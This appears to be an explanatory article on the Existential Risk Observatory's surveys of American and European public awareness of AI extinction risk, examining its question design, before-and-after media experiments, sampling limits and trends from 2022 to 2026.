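# The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys on media coverage and public awareness of AI existential risk

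## The organisation and how it measures awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory is a nonprofit organisation in Amsterdam that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable-energy engineer who had founded and sold an electric-car charging company, started it in May 2021. Its main concern is artificial intelligence. It has surveyed the public since December 2022, at first to find out whether an article or video about AI and extinction changes what people believe. Later it also began tracking how many Americans think of AI when they consider how humanity might end.

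The organisation uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which covers human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, and a permanent dystopia. Its surveys ask only about extinction, which respondents can understand without an explanation.

Barten told Fleming (2024), in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late?*, that the idea goes back to a lecture he heard in London about five years before the interview. Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in the lecture that humanity could well die out through its own technology. Barten was shocked by the prospect and by how little systematic effort was going into avoiding it.

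### Why awareness, and why newspapers

Barten posts under his first name, Otto, on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He laid out the plan there in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (Otto, 2021). He argued that researchers on extinction risks understandably put their research first, so hardly anyone explains the subject to a general audience, and most people have never heard of the concept. He expected greater public awareness to bring more talent and funding into the field and lead more institutes to take it up. He also expected people who already knew of the risks to give them higher priority, and a more diverse field to develop more robust responses.

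These five gains all describe a small field growing because outsiders hear of it, and none is a law or treaty. By 2024 Barten also had a political argument for raising awareness. The organisation was then proposing a treaty under which the leading AI nations would pause large training runs once AI came too close to escaping human control, and he told Fleming that governments would be hard to persuade while few of their citizens had heard of the danger. The change matters for measurement because a few hundred well-placed readers might be enough to bring in talent and money, whereas a treaty needs something closer to a national majority.

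The founding post also addressed the worry that such publicity could cause panic, depression or passivity, or make the subject party-political. Barten's team had looked at social-media responses to earlier pieces in outlets such as *The Guardian* and *The Economist* and found little sign of these effects. This is weak evidence about depression, because readers who become depressed may not post about it. As a precaution, the organisation also promised to leave out technical details of how any particular catastrophe might happen.

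The organisation chose traditional media over social media for two reasons. A newspaper article leaves room for a careful message, while a social media post may have to be sensational to get noticed. A newspaper also reaches a sizeable audience and lends the message some of its credibility. Barten has since written for a larger market. TIME's *Otto Barten* page lists four opinion pieces between February 2023 and November 2024, and the organisation later tested the earliest on survey participants.

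In the post, Otto also promised that the organisation would study how best to communicate these risks, because very little research on this existed. It would compare methods of communication and use the findings to guide its outreach. The surveys grew out of this promise.

### From counting articles to questioning readers

The organisation's first measure was the number of articles in major news outlets that mentioned existential risk in a relevant context. It aimed to raise the Dutch number by at least 25% by the end of March 2022. During 2021, the national print media in the Netherlands ran seven articles on existential risk and AI without the organisation's help. The organisation added two of its own, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam paper *Het Parool*. These two articles raised the total by 29%, which met the target.

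With a base that small, each article adds 14 percentage points, so one op-ed would have missed the target and two exceeded it. A larger problem is that article counts don't measure the effect on readers. The two papers claimed a combined readership of about 1.2 million, but that figure covers everyone who might open the paper, whether or not they read the op-ed. To estimate how many people saw the op-ed, finished it and thought differently afterwards, the organisation at first relied on a general figure from earlier research on op-eds. It had also run sponsored social media campaigns to test which angles, such as climate, pandemics and personal impact, attracted the most interest. To learn how an article affected readers' beliefs, it had to ask people who had just read one.

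Alexia Georgiadis, a researcher at the organisation, wrote up the first such study, and Otto (2023) describes its procedure in *Paper Summary*. Georgiadis recruited 500 adults in the United States and the Netherlands through Prolific, an online platform that supplies paid survey participants. The study consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each, and each survey used a different news article or video. Participants used a Google Forms questionnaire to answer questions about human extinction, read or watch the item, and then answer the same questions again, along with some open questions where they could explain any change of mind.

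The organisation repeated the procedure in April 2023 with 350 participants, all in the United States. *AI X-risk in the News* describes a question added in that round, in which participants rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* covers further questions from the same round about whether AI laboratories should pause their most advanced work.

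### The three-causes question

Everything the organisation has published since relies mainly on one item in the questionnaire. Barten gave its wording in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post of December 2025: "Please list three events, in order of probability ..." Participants get no list to choose from and no hint that the researchers care about AI.

Participants count as aware if they name AI, or something close to it, among the three events, and as unaware otherwise. "Robots" and "computers" qualify, but "technology" does not. Someone who wrote "technology" may have meant AI, but may equally have meant gene editing or missiles, so the rule tends to undercount awareness.

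In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) put nearly the same question to 1,452 British adults for the research group Rethink Priorities. They made a similar distinction, placing AI and robots in one category and technology in general in another. They also explain that an open question, unlike a list, picks up the dangers that come to mind spontaneously and stops people from ticking a risk they had never considered until they saw it. However, it misses anyone who would find extinction by AI plausible if somebody raised it, and perhaps also people who thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly. It also doesn't show how likely a participant thinks each of the three events is, so two people can give identical lists even if one thinks all three are nearly certain and the other thinks they are very unlikely.

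"Aware" therefore has a narrow meaning in these surveys. Someone who has read three books on AI risk but ranks it fourth, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, counts as unaware. Barten has conceded this but doubts that it makes much difference. He still prefers the open question to asking for probabilities. In the comments under *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, he explained that many people will give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they see no existential risk from AI.

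Comparing people's answers to the same question before and after the media item measured the item's effect. The answers from before the item also showed how many people thought of AI unprompted, and *AI X-risk in the News* compared those from December 2022 with those from April 2023. Later rounds, each with about 300 American adults, continued the series.

### Scoring one participant

The before-and-after studies use two main indicators. The Human Extinction Events indicator is based on the three-causes question. A participant counts as more aware if AI appears only in the second list, or if it ranks higher there than in the first. For the Human Extinction Percentage indicator, participants estimate the probability, in per cent, that AI will cause human extinction in the next century. A participant counts as more aware if the second estimate is higher than the first.

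Suppose a bookkeeper from Ohio named Karen takes part. She first lists climate change, an asteroid strike and a pandemic. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Paper Summary*, Barten called such answers typical. Karen then enters 5% for the probability that AI causes extinction. After reading a newspaper article in which a well-known scientist warns about AI, she answers the same questions again. This time she lists climate change, AI and a pandemic, and enters 12%. Karen counts as more aware on both indicators. She would have scored the same on the first if she had listed AI third, and on the second if her estimate had risen only to 6%.

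If she had written "technology" the second time, the first indicator would have recorded no effect. If AI had been at the top of her list from the start, it could not have risen, and she would have counted as unaffected however much the article impressed her.

Suppose Karen finds the article overblown and lowers her estimate from 5% to 1%. The Human Extinction Percentage indicator classifies her as "no effect", the same as someone who entered 5% both times, because it only separates people whose estimates rose from everyone else. It can therefore show that most people's awareness increased even when the average estimate fell. If six people in ten raise their estimate by one percentage point and the other four lower theirs by twenty, the indicator shows 60% with increased awareness, while the average estimate has fallen by 7.4 points.

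In a comment on Otto's summary, Vasco Grilo proposed using the change in the average instead, because it reflects both the direction and the size of each change. Barten replied that the full paper did compare average changes between surveys and countries, and that its methods section should have made this clear. The organisation therefore reports its probability results in two forms, and only the averages account for people who lowered their estimates. The Human Extinction Events indicator has no such average. Its published rule covers participants who kept AI at the same rank and those who never mentioned it, but has no category for those who moved AI down the list or dropped it.

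### What a before-and-after design can isolate

The organisation asked the same people the same questions before and after an intervention, without a control group. Textbooks call this a one-group pretest-posttest design. In *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education*, Bierer, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2025) warn newcomers to research that this design can establish that a change occurred, but not what caused it. In their example, a hospital gives its trainee doctors a year-long course and tests them before and after. Scores rise, but the hospital's other programmes on the same subject, or the experience the trainees gained over the year, could also have raised them.

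Outside events of that sort are unlikely to affect the Observatory's studies, because participants complete the whole questionnaire in one sitting. The questionnaire itself is more likely to distort the results. Its opening part includes the question about the probability of extinction by AI, which draws participants' attention to AI before they reach the second round of questions, whatever the article in between is about.

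A control group helps separate the article's effect from the effect of being asked the questions. Researchers randomly assign half the participants to read the AI article and half to read the gardening article, and everyone answers the same questions before and after reading. If 15 of 50 people in the AI group and 5 of 50 in the gardening group name AI only the second time, the questions account for roughly 10 percentage points of the AI group's increase and the article for the remaining 20. Without the gardening group, all 30 points would appear to come from the article.

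Demand effects may also affect the answers. *Demand effects in survey experiments* defines these as bias that arises when people infer the purpose of a study and answer so as to help confirm its hypothesis. Participants who have just read a warning about AI and are then asked the extinction questions again can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. But repeating the questions can also have the opposite effect, because people like to appear consistent and may stick to what they said a few minutes ago.

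The general evidence on how much this matters in practice is fairly reassuring. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from recent tests that the effects probably have limited impact and that good design normally deals with them. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six political-science experiments with 13,163 American adults, some of whom answered the key question twice and some only once. Asking twice made the measured effects slightly smaller. However, all six experiments compared people's answers under different conditions, so a distortion common to those conditions would largely cancel out, which it would not do in a study with a single group.

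People who take paid surveys on Prolific are not a cross-section of the country. In a comment on the summary by Otto, Peter Wildeford described Prolific's unadjusted American participants as quite liberal and quite educated, and said 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The usual remedy is weighting, which adjusts the results so that the make-up of the sample matches that of the population. If a sample had 74 Biden voters and 26 Trump voters in a country that split evenly, each Biden voter would count as about 0.68 of a person and each Trump voter as about 1.92. If 10% of the Biden voters and 5% of the Trump voters named AI, the raw figure would be 8.7% and the weighted one 7.5%.

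Elsey and Moss weighted their British sample by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote, whereas the Observatory reports unweighted percentages. Weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers have recorded. If people who take paid online surveys read more about AI than otherwise similar people do, weighting by age and vote will not remove the difference.

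## Before-and-after tests of articles and videos, 2022–2023

Georgiadis ran the first study in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Three of the ten items were English-language videos: a set of warnings by Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. Four were English-language articles, from CNBC, Salon, Vox and *The Washington Post*, and three came from the Dutch newspapers *AD* and *Trouw*.

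According to Otto, an average of 40% of participants counted as more aware on the Human Extinction Events indicator. The share ranged from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest, or from 13 to 32 people out of 50. The average probability that participants gave for extinction by AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The other 60% neither added AI to their list nor moved it up, minutes after reading or watching something about its dangers. Fewer than one in ten had named AI beforehand, so people who already ranked it too high to move it up explain very little of this. Most presumably still thought three other dangers were likelier, or did not bother to revise a list they had just typed.

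Videos had a larger effect than articles. Otto's summary gives the difference as 4.8%, which probably means percentage points of stated probability. If so, viewers raised their estimates by about 10 points on average and readers by about 5. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test included only three videos, all in English and each centered on a famous person, while three of the seven articles were in Dutch. The result is therefore better evidence about these particular videos than about video in general.

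Women raised their estimates by 4.3 points more than men (p < 0.01), and participants with a bachelor's degree raised theirs by 3.0 points more than participants with other levels of education (p < 0.05). The education result is less secure because Georgiadis looked at at least five characteristics, including age, country and field of work, and five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive.

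### Why the CNN video did well

Two commenters on Otto's summary disagreed about why the CNN video stood out. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that viewers trusted Hawking as a genius without the political baggage of Musk or PewDiePie. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable effects. He thought the result might be explained by the smooth delivery of James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author, whose interview runs from 1:20 to the end of the CNN video at 5:51.

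Kraus's comparison weakens Miller's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the CNBC piece was text and Hawking may make more of an impression on screen. Kraus's own explanation is based on one speaker in one clip. An experiment could test it by having Barrat and a less fluent speaker read the same script, each to a different randomly chosen group.

Another commenter, Joshc, suspected that longer items worked better and asked for a plot of effect against word count. Barten replied in April 2023 that the team didn't have time to make one then, but the write-up of the second study, published three weeks later, included a similar analysis.

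### Seven more items, April 2023

For the second study, the organisation showed seven new items to 50 Americans each. The items included CNN coverage featuring the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI experiments should pause, and CNBC coverage featuring Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, on the case for a six-month pause. In the video *How to stop AI going rogue* (2023), The Economist's correspondent Arjun Ramani explains what could go wrong.

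Two items were opinion pieces in TIME. In *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, Barten and Yampolskiy (2023) presented the organisation's own message. In the other, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a shutdown of advanced AI development. The last two items were a Fox News article whose headline quoted a scientist's remark that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", and a Fox News video about the White House's response to concerns about AI.

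The Existential Risk Observatory published these results in *AI X-risk in the News*:

| Item | More aware (Events indicator) | Rise in mean stated probability | Rise in mean concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
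| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

Overall, the second study's results were similar to the first's. The seven items average somewhere between 41% and 43% on the Events indicator, compared with 40% in December, and the mean stated probability rose by about 7.6 points, compared with 6.8. This agreement makes it unlikely that the first result was a fluke of one set of items or one group of participants, but it does not rule out a bias shared by both studies.

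Barten's op-ed tied with the Fox News article for the smallest average rise in stated probability. The median estimate rose less for CNN, both Fox News items and Barten's op-ed than for the other items, so a few participants with very large changes may have raised the means for CNN and the Fox News video. For example, if five of 50 people raise their estimates by 80 points and the rest do not change theirs, the mean rises by 8 points and the median does not change.

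### Do trusted outlets work better?

The organisation concluded that items from reputable sources have more effect. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% of those who read the Fox News article and 62% of those who watched the Fox News video.

With 50 people per item, most of the ranking in the table could be due to chance. A score of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. If two items were equally effective, a gap at least as wide as 48% against 30% (24 people against 15) would still appear in about 6.5% of comparisons, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The Economist's 52% against 30% meets that threshold (p = 0.025), but seven items make 21 possible pairs, and the widest gap among that many pairs will often look significant by luck. To have an 80% chance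 of detecting a true difference between 48% and 30%, the organisation would have needed about 110 people per item.

Pooling the items makes the difference clearer. The four top-scoring items moved 98 of 200 people, while the two Fox News items moved about 30 of 100, a gap that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.002). The difference remains significant when Barten's op-ed is added at the bottom of its possible range. The Fox News items therefore probably had less effect on the Events indicator, but trust in the outlet is only one possible reason.

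The items also differed in content. In Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, the reporter Peter Doocy questions the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about fears that AI will outpace humans, but nobody sets out the case for extinction risk. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reported that she laughed when Doocy asked whether "literally everyone on Earth will die". Viewers who saw an official laugh off the danger may have taken it less seriously, whichever channel showed the exchange.

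The organisation also suggested that the presence of well-known people or professors made the CNN, CNBC and TIME items more effective. But the phrase "not inconceivable" in the Fox News headline came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, who used it in a CBS interview, according to KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'*. A journalist presented The Economist's video, which scored highest.

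The two TIME pieces allow a better comparison because the outlet is the same. Yudkowsky's piece raised the mean estimate by 11 points, and Barten and Yampolskiy's raised it by 4. That gap is as wide as any between two outlets in the table, so trust in the outlet cannot be the main explanation for the differences in stated probability. The Fox News video matched The Economist on this measure, which also suggests that trust is not the main explanation.

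The items also differed in length, which complicates comparisons between them. Combining the English-language items from both studies, the organisation found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones, and longer videos slightly more than shorter ones. Each trend is based on a handful of items, some of which do not fit. The *Washington Post* article was about as long as the Salon one but much less effective, and the first CNN video did far better than the second. The *Post* article was also much less effective than readers' trust in the paper would predict. The organisation called for more data before drawing firm conclusions.

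Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, raised two objections to the studies. One was the political lean of Prolific's American participants. This matters a great deal for a comparison involving Fox News, because fewer people will trust the network in a sample where three-quarters voted for Biden than in the country as a whole. The same items might also rank differently among Republicans. With only 50 people per item, weighting the sample by past vote would have made each result depend heavily on the answers of perhaps a dozen Trump voters.

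The organisation could have tested its explanation more directly with answers it already had. About 31 of the 50 people who watched the Fox News video trusted the channel and 19 did not. The two groups saw the same video, so comparing them would have kept the content, speaker and length the same, although people who trust Fox News also differ in other ways. The organisation speculated that those who trusted the channel might have changed their estimates the most, but it did not report the comparison.

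Wildeford also asked whether 300 people were enough to support inferences. The organisation replied that this depends on the size of the effect. A small sample can show a rise from 5% to 50%, but detecting a difference of one percentage point requires a much larger one. It stood by its conclusions and said that larger studies by others would be valuable. The reply is sound for the overall change between the two sets of answers, but it does not support the ranking of individual items, where the differences are much smaller.

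### Support for a pause

In March 2023 an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The April questionnaire asked participants, before and after reading or watching the item, whether laboratories should pause this training and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if they did not act quickly. Participants could answer yes, no or maybe.

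The Existential Risk Observatory reported in *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* that "yes" to a pause by laboratories rose from 24% to 39% on average, and "yes" to a government moratorium from 22% to 35%. The post often combines "yes" and "maybe", which raises the figures to 61% before and 73% after for laboratories, and 56% and 69% for the government. This is the basis for its claim that a majority thought development beyond GPT-4 should either stop or be considered for a pause. "Maybe" is a natural answer for someone who has never thought about the matter, and fewer than half answered "yes" to either question even after seeing the article or video.

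As support rose, "no" answers fell more than "maybe" answers. For laboratories, "no" fell from 39% to 27% and "maybe" from 37% to 34%. For the government, "no" fell from 44% to 31% while "maybe" stayed at 34%. These totals do not show that opponents moved directly to "yes", because some people may have moved from "no" to "maybe" and others from "maybe" to "yes".

Before the item, 70% of participants who wanted laboratories to pause also wanted the government to enforce the pause; after it, 80% did. About 85% of those who said no to a pause also said no to government enforcement, both before and after.

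The post reports 300 participants, 50 per survey, but its companion lists the same seven items and reports 350. Either the post's averages leave out one survey or the 300 is a mistake. The post also says that "yes" answers to a laboratory pause fell in "the Fox News survey", but there were two Fox News surveys.

Support for a laboratory pause was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, at 54% each. These were the items in which Russell and Marcus argued for a pause, so participants had just heard an expert recommend one when they were asked about it. The Economist's video made more people name AI as a cause of extinction but did not produce the most support for a pause. This suggests that an organisation that wants a treaty may need different articles to raise awareness of the danger and to build support for a particular policy.

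Participants also rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause. The mean rose by 1.5 points after the CNN item and after Yudkowsky's article, by 1.2 after the CNBC item, by 0.1 after the Fox News article, and by 0.3 after the Fox News video. The scale measures intended turnout, so a committed opponent of a pause could also score 10.

The first study had asked more general policy questions. Participants who had become more aware widely endorsed government regulation of AI, but support for military involvement in AI development did not rise. The media items therefore did not increase support for every kind of state action.

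### The second answer is no longer unprompted

The three-causes question measures unprompted awareness only the first time participants answer it. By the second time, they have just spent several minutes on an article or video about AI, so AI is the most obvious answer to add. The Events indicator therefore shows how many people are willing to put AI among their top three when it is fresh in their minds. Someone who lists AI then might not think of it if asked again a month later without a reminder.

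The April questionnaire also drew more attention to AI than the first did before participants saw the articles or videos, because it added questions about concern, a pause and voting. The organisation lists the short time span, the reliance on self-reports and the restriction to English-speaking Americans as limitations, but not the lack of a control group.

A later study gives some idea of what a control group might have shown. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes the results of a poll by Katja Grace and Nathan Young of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, on arguments that AI is dangerous. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, both before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. One of the eleven was a control argument, that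 AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The mean estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the real arguments. The control, a passage about music, ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments. The survey introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, so it was not a neutral text. Each argument had only about 45 readers. Even so, the result suggests that the setting alone can raise some people's answers, and that a rise after reading does not prove that the reader found the content convincing.

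Vasco Grilo had objected to the Observatory's rule for scoring stated probabilities. Under that rule, AI Impacts would have reported that 20% of participants became more aware and 80% showed no effect. The 80% would have included the 15% who lowered their estimates.

Small changes in presentation also affected the results. In the first of the four polls, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. The argument from expert opinion did worst, possibly because it mentioned 5% as an example of experts' estimates. A commenter pointed out that the average participant had started at 24% and may have moved towards the lower number.

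These results show how much a before-and-after result can depend on details that a study without a comparison group does not test. They do not show that the Observatory's 6.8-point rise was mostly an artefact, because an article or a video has far more room to persuade than a short argument, and the two studies used different questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 and found a rise close to the Observatory's. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers the researchers could match,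 the mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same answer band.

The change depended strongly on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it supports the Observatory's choice to write for people new to the argument. However, the groups were small, and participants rated their own familiarity only afterwards.

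The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and possible social pressure to report a higher risk. The matched figures exclude another 40 people who answered only the first survey. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured rise is too large.

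## Surveys of unprompted awareness, 2022–2026

The organisation has asked Americans the three-causes question five times. The share naming AI unprompted rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in the summer of 2026.

The latest figure comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's post *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The post was online by 19 August 2026 and mentions events of that summer, so the survey probably took place in August or shortly before. The table below assumes August. The table's margins of error are at the 95% confidence level and cover only random sampling error.

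| Survey | Sample | Named AI | Change since previous survey (points) | Change per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 350 | 7% ± 3 | | |
| April 2023 | 350 | 12% ± 3 | 5 ± 4 | 16 ± 13 |
| April 2024 | 300 | 15% ± 4 | 3 ± 5 | 3 ± 5 |
| December 2025 | 300 | 24% ± 5 | 9 ± 6 | 5 ± 4 |
| August 2026 | 300 | 34% ± 5 | 10 ± 7 | 15 ± 11 |

Barten's recent posts give a sample of 300 for the whole series, but the first two rounds were probably larger. The April 2023 study had 350 American participants. In December 2022, seven English-language items with 50 people each would also make 350 Americans. The published figure of 6.9% is consistent with 24 people out of 350, but no whole number of people out of 300 rounds to 6.9%.

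When the Existential Risk Observatory first compared two survey rounds, it wrongly described the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as "a growth of 178 percent". The second figure is 178% of the first, so the growth was 78%.

Three of the four increases are larger than chance would usually produce. If awareness had not changed between December 2022 and April 2023, two samples of this size would differ by 5.4 points or more only about 1.5% of the time. For the rises from 15% to 24% and from 24% to 34%, the probability is below 1%. The rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, since a difference that large would appear in almost a third of comparisons even if awareness had not changed. Over the whole period, awareness rose by 27 points, plus or minus 6, which sampling error cannot explain.

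Barten puts little weight on any single result, because some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. He wrote that the 34% by itself is not "a very meaningful number". He has more confidence in the direction of change. This is sensible, since careless answers will not create a trend if they are about equally common in every round. But they may not be equally common, because by 2026 a participant in a hurry could paste an open question into a chatbot, whose list of extinction risks would quite likely include AI. The posts do not mention any check for this.

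### Whether the curve is steepening

The title of the August post also includes the claim that "the curve is steepening", but in the text Barten calls this conclusion more speculative. He suggests that awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT, but says this will remain somewhat uncertain with so few data points.

Unprompted awareness grew by about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025 and by 15 points a year after that, but sampling error could easily account for the difference. The last interval is only eight months long, and converting it to a yearly rate multiplies the sampling error by one and a half. The two rates also share the December 2025 reading. If that sample happened to contain too few people who think of AI, the earlier growth would look too slow and the later growth too fast. Allowing for both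 effects, the difference between the rates is 9.6 points a year, with a margin of error of 13.2. Starting the comparison in April 2023 instead gives a difference of 10.6 points, with a margin of 12.2.

The survey results are consistent with steady growth in awareness. If awareness had risen by 6.4 points a year from 7.7% in December 2022, the five readings would have been about 8%, 10%, 16%, 27% and 31%, and every published figure is within its margin of error of that line. Growth may have sped up in 2026, but the organisation would have needed roughly 1,150 people in each of the last three surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of the size Barten describes.

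### What other surveys found

Elsey and Moss asked almost the same question in a British survey in the summer of 2024, which is the nearest thing to an independent check. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. The estimate was 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events and 10% for natural disasters.

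The Observatory got a much higher figure for Britain in the same year. It published its 2024 results in the report *Trends in Public Attitude Towards Existential Risk And Artificial Intelligence*. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, lists 19% awareness in the Netherlands and the UK among the Observatory's findings, alongside the American rise from 7% to 15%. If the British sample was the usual 300 or so, a gap as wide as that between 9% and 19% would almost never arise by chance.

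Both teams recruited through Prolific, so the choice of platform cannot explain the gap. Elsey and Moss weighted their answers and removed people who typed nonsense more than once. Their AI category covered robots and artificial intelligence, while the Observatory also accepts "computers", though many people would have to write "computers" to add ten points. Each survey's description on Prolific might matter too, because participants choose which surveys to take, and a description that mentions AI would attract people interested in it. Whatever the reason, two competent attempts at the same measurement differed by a factor of two, so the level of awareness in the American series may be off by a similar factor, even if the upward trend is real.

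PauseAI also lists a rise in American support for a government-mandated pause from 56% to 66%. The 56% matches the April 2023 figure for participants who answered "yes" or "maybe" before seeing a media item. Only 22% answered "yes", so the 66% probably also includes many undecided people.

The polling company YouGov asks people to choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list. More people should choose AI this way, because the list reminds them of it. This seems to have happened in Britain, where YouGov (2023) found that 17% chose robots or AI, up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016. Elsey and Moss got a lower figure with an open question a year later, which fits their warning that such questions miss some people who would name AI if prompted.

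In the United States the pattern is reversed. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 16% of 1,128 American adult citizens picked robots or AI from a list in August 2025. Four months later, the Observatory got 24% without offering a list. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the eight-point difference.

Part of the reason may be that YouGov's respondents gave fewer answers. The percentages on its list add up to about 208, or roughly two causes per person, while people given three blank spaces tend to fill all of them. Scaled to three answers each, YouGov's 16% would become 23%. That would close the gap, but it would also mean that the reminder had no effect on Americans, which is hard to reconcile with the British results. Age may also have contributed, since 21% of Americans under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those 65 and over, and people who take paid online surveys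 are often young.

Asking directly about AI produces far higher numbers. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In the same month, only 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI unprompted. By the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

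When YouGov (2023) repeated the direct question in November 2023 with 1,989 adults, 43% were concerned, slightly fewer than in April. This supports one detail of the Observatory's series, the small, statistically uncertain rise in unprompted awareness between April 2023 and April 2024. Interest in the subject seems to have levelled off for a while after the first months of ChatGPT.

### Competition for three places

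A LessWrong commenter objected that someone who knows about the risk from AI but ranks three other causes higher counts as unaware. In a reply under the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 post, Barten doubted that this matters much. He argued that most people regard human extinction as almost absurd, and that very few would have three other serious extinction worries that could push AI off the list.

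The British data make this less convincing. Of the 1,452 people in Elsey and Moss's sample, 1,302 gave exactly three answers that fitted the study's categories. Most of these people may not worry about extinction, but they can still think of three ways it might happen. Climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic are enough to fill the form, so AI is counted only if a respondent names it in place of one of the familiar answers.

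Elsey and Moss found a possible example of this. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. They were also much less likely to name climate change, which may have left room for a less obvious answer. YouGov's American list shows a similar pattern: 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats chose climate change, while 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. The difference on AI is small enough to be due to chance, and Elsey and Moss advise caution about their own finding.

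The same competition could affect the trend. If nearly everyone names three causes, AI can gain 27 points only if other answers lose about as many. Some of those losses may have nothing to do with AI. Memories of COVID-19 were fresher in December 2022 than in August 2026, and a person who has stopped worrying about pandemics can name another cause instead. The Observatory's posts report only the share for AI, so readers cannot see which answers declined. Barten offers the data to anyone who asks, and counting the other causes in each round would show how much this matters.

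The question can also overstate concern. A participant may write "AI" in the third space only because the form asks for three events. In Britain, the share who chose AI from YouGov's list of possible causes of human extinction rose by ten points between February 2022 and 2023, but the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around 10%.

Barten concluded from the 24% reading that awareness was "robustly rising", that an appreciable minority was concerned, and that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. The data support the first conclusion well, but the three-causes question does not measure concern, so the second needs other evidence. Another commenter thought the organisation was underrating its success, since a quarter of the public naming AI meant that awareness-raising was nearly done. That may be true if the aim is to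 make the idea widely known, but not if the aim is a treaty.

### What caused the rise

In 2023 the organisation suggested that media coverage of ChatGPT's release might explain the increase from 7% to 12%. In August 2026 Barten said his personal impression was that faster progress in AI and "the rogue AI summer", with its accompanying media attention, may have caused the latest rise. "Rogue" AI usually means a system that acts outside human control.

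Both explanations combine events with reporting about them, and five readings of a national average cannot separate their effects. Most people learn about new AI systems and incidents from the news, so coverage and events rise together. Even if coverage caused the changes in awareness, the series would not show whether articles about extinction had more effect than ordinary technology reporting, which is the distinction that matters to an organisation that places articles about extinction.

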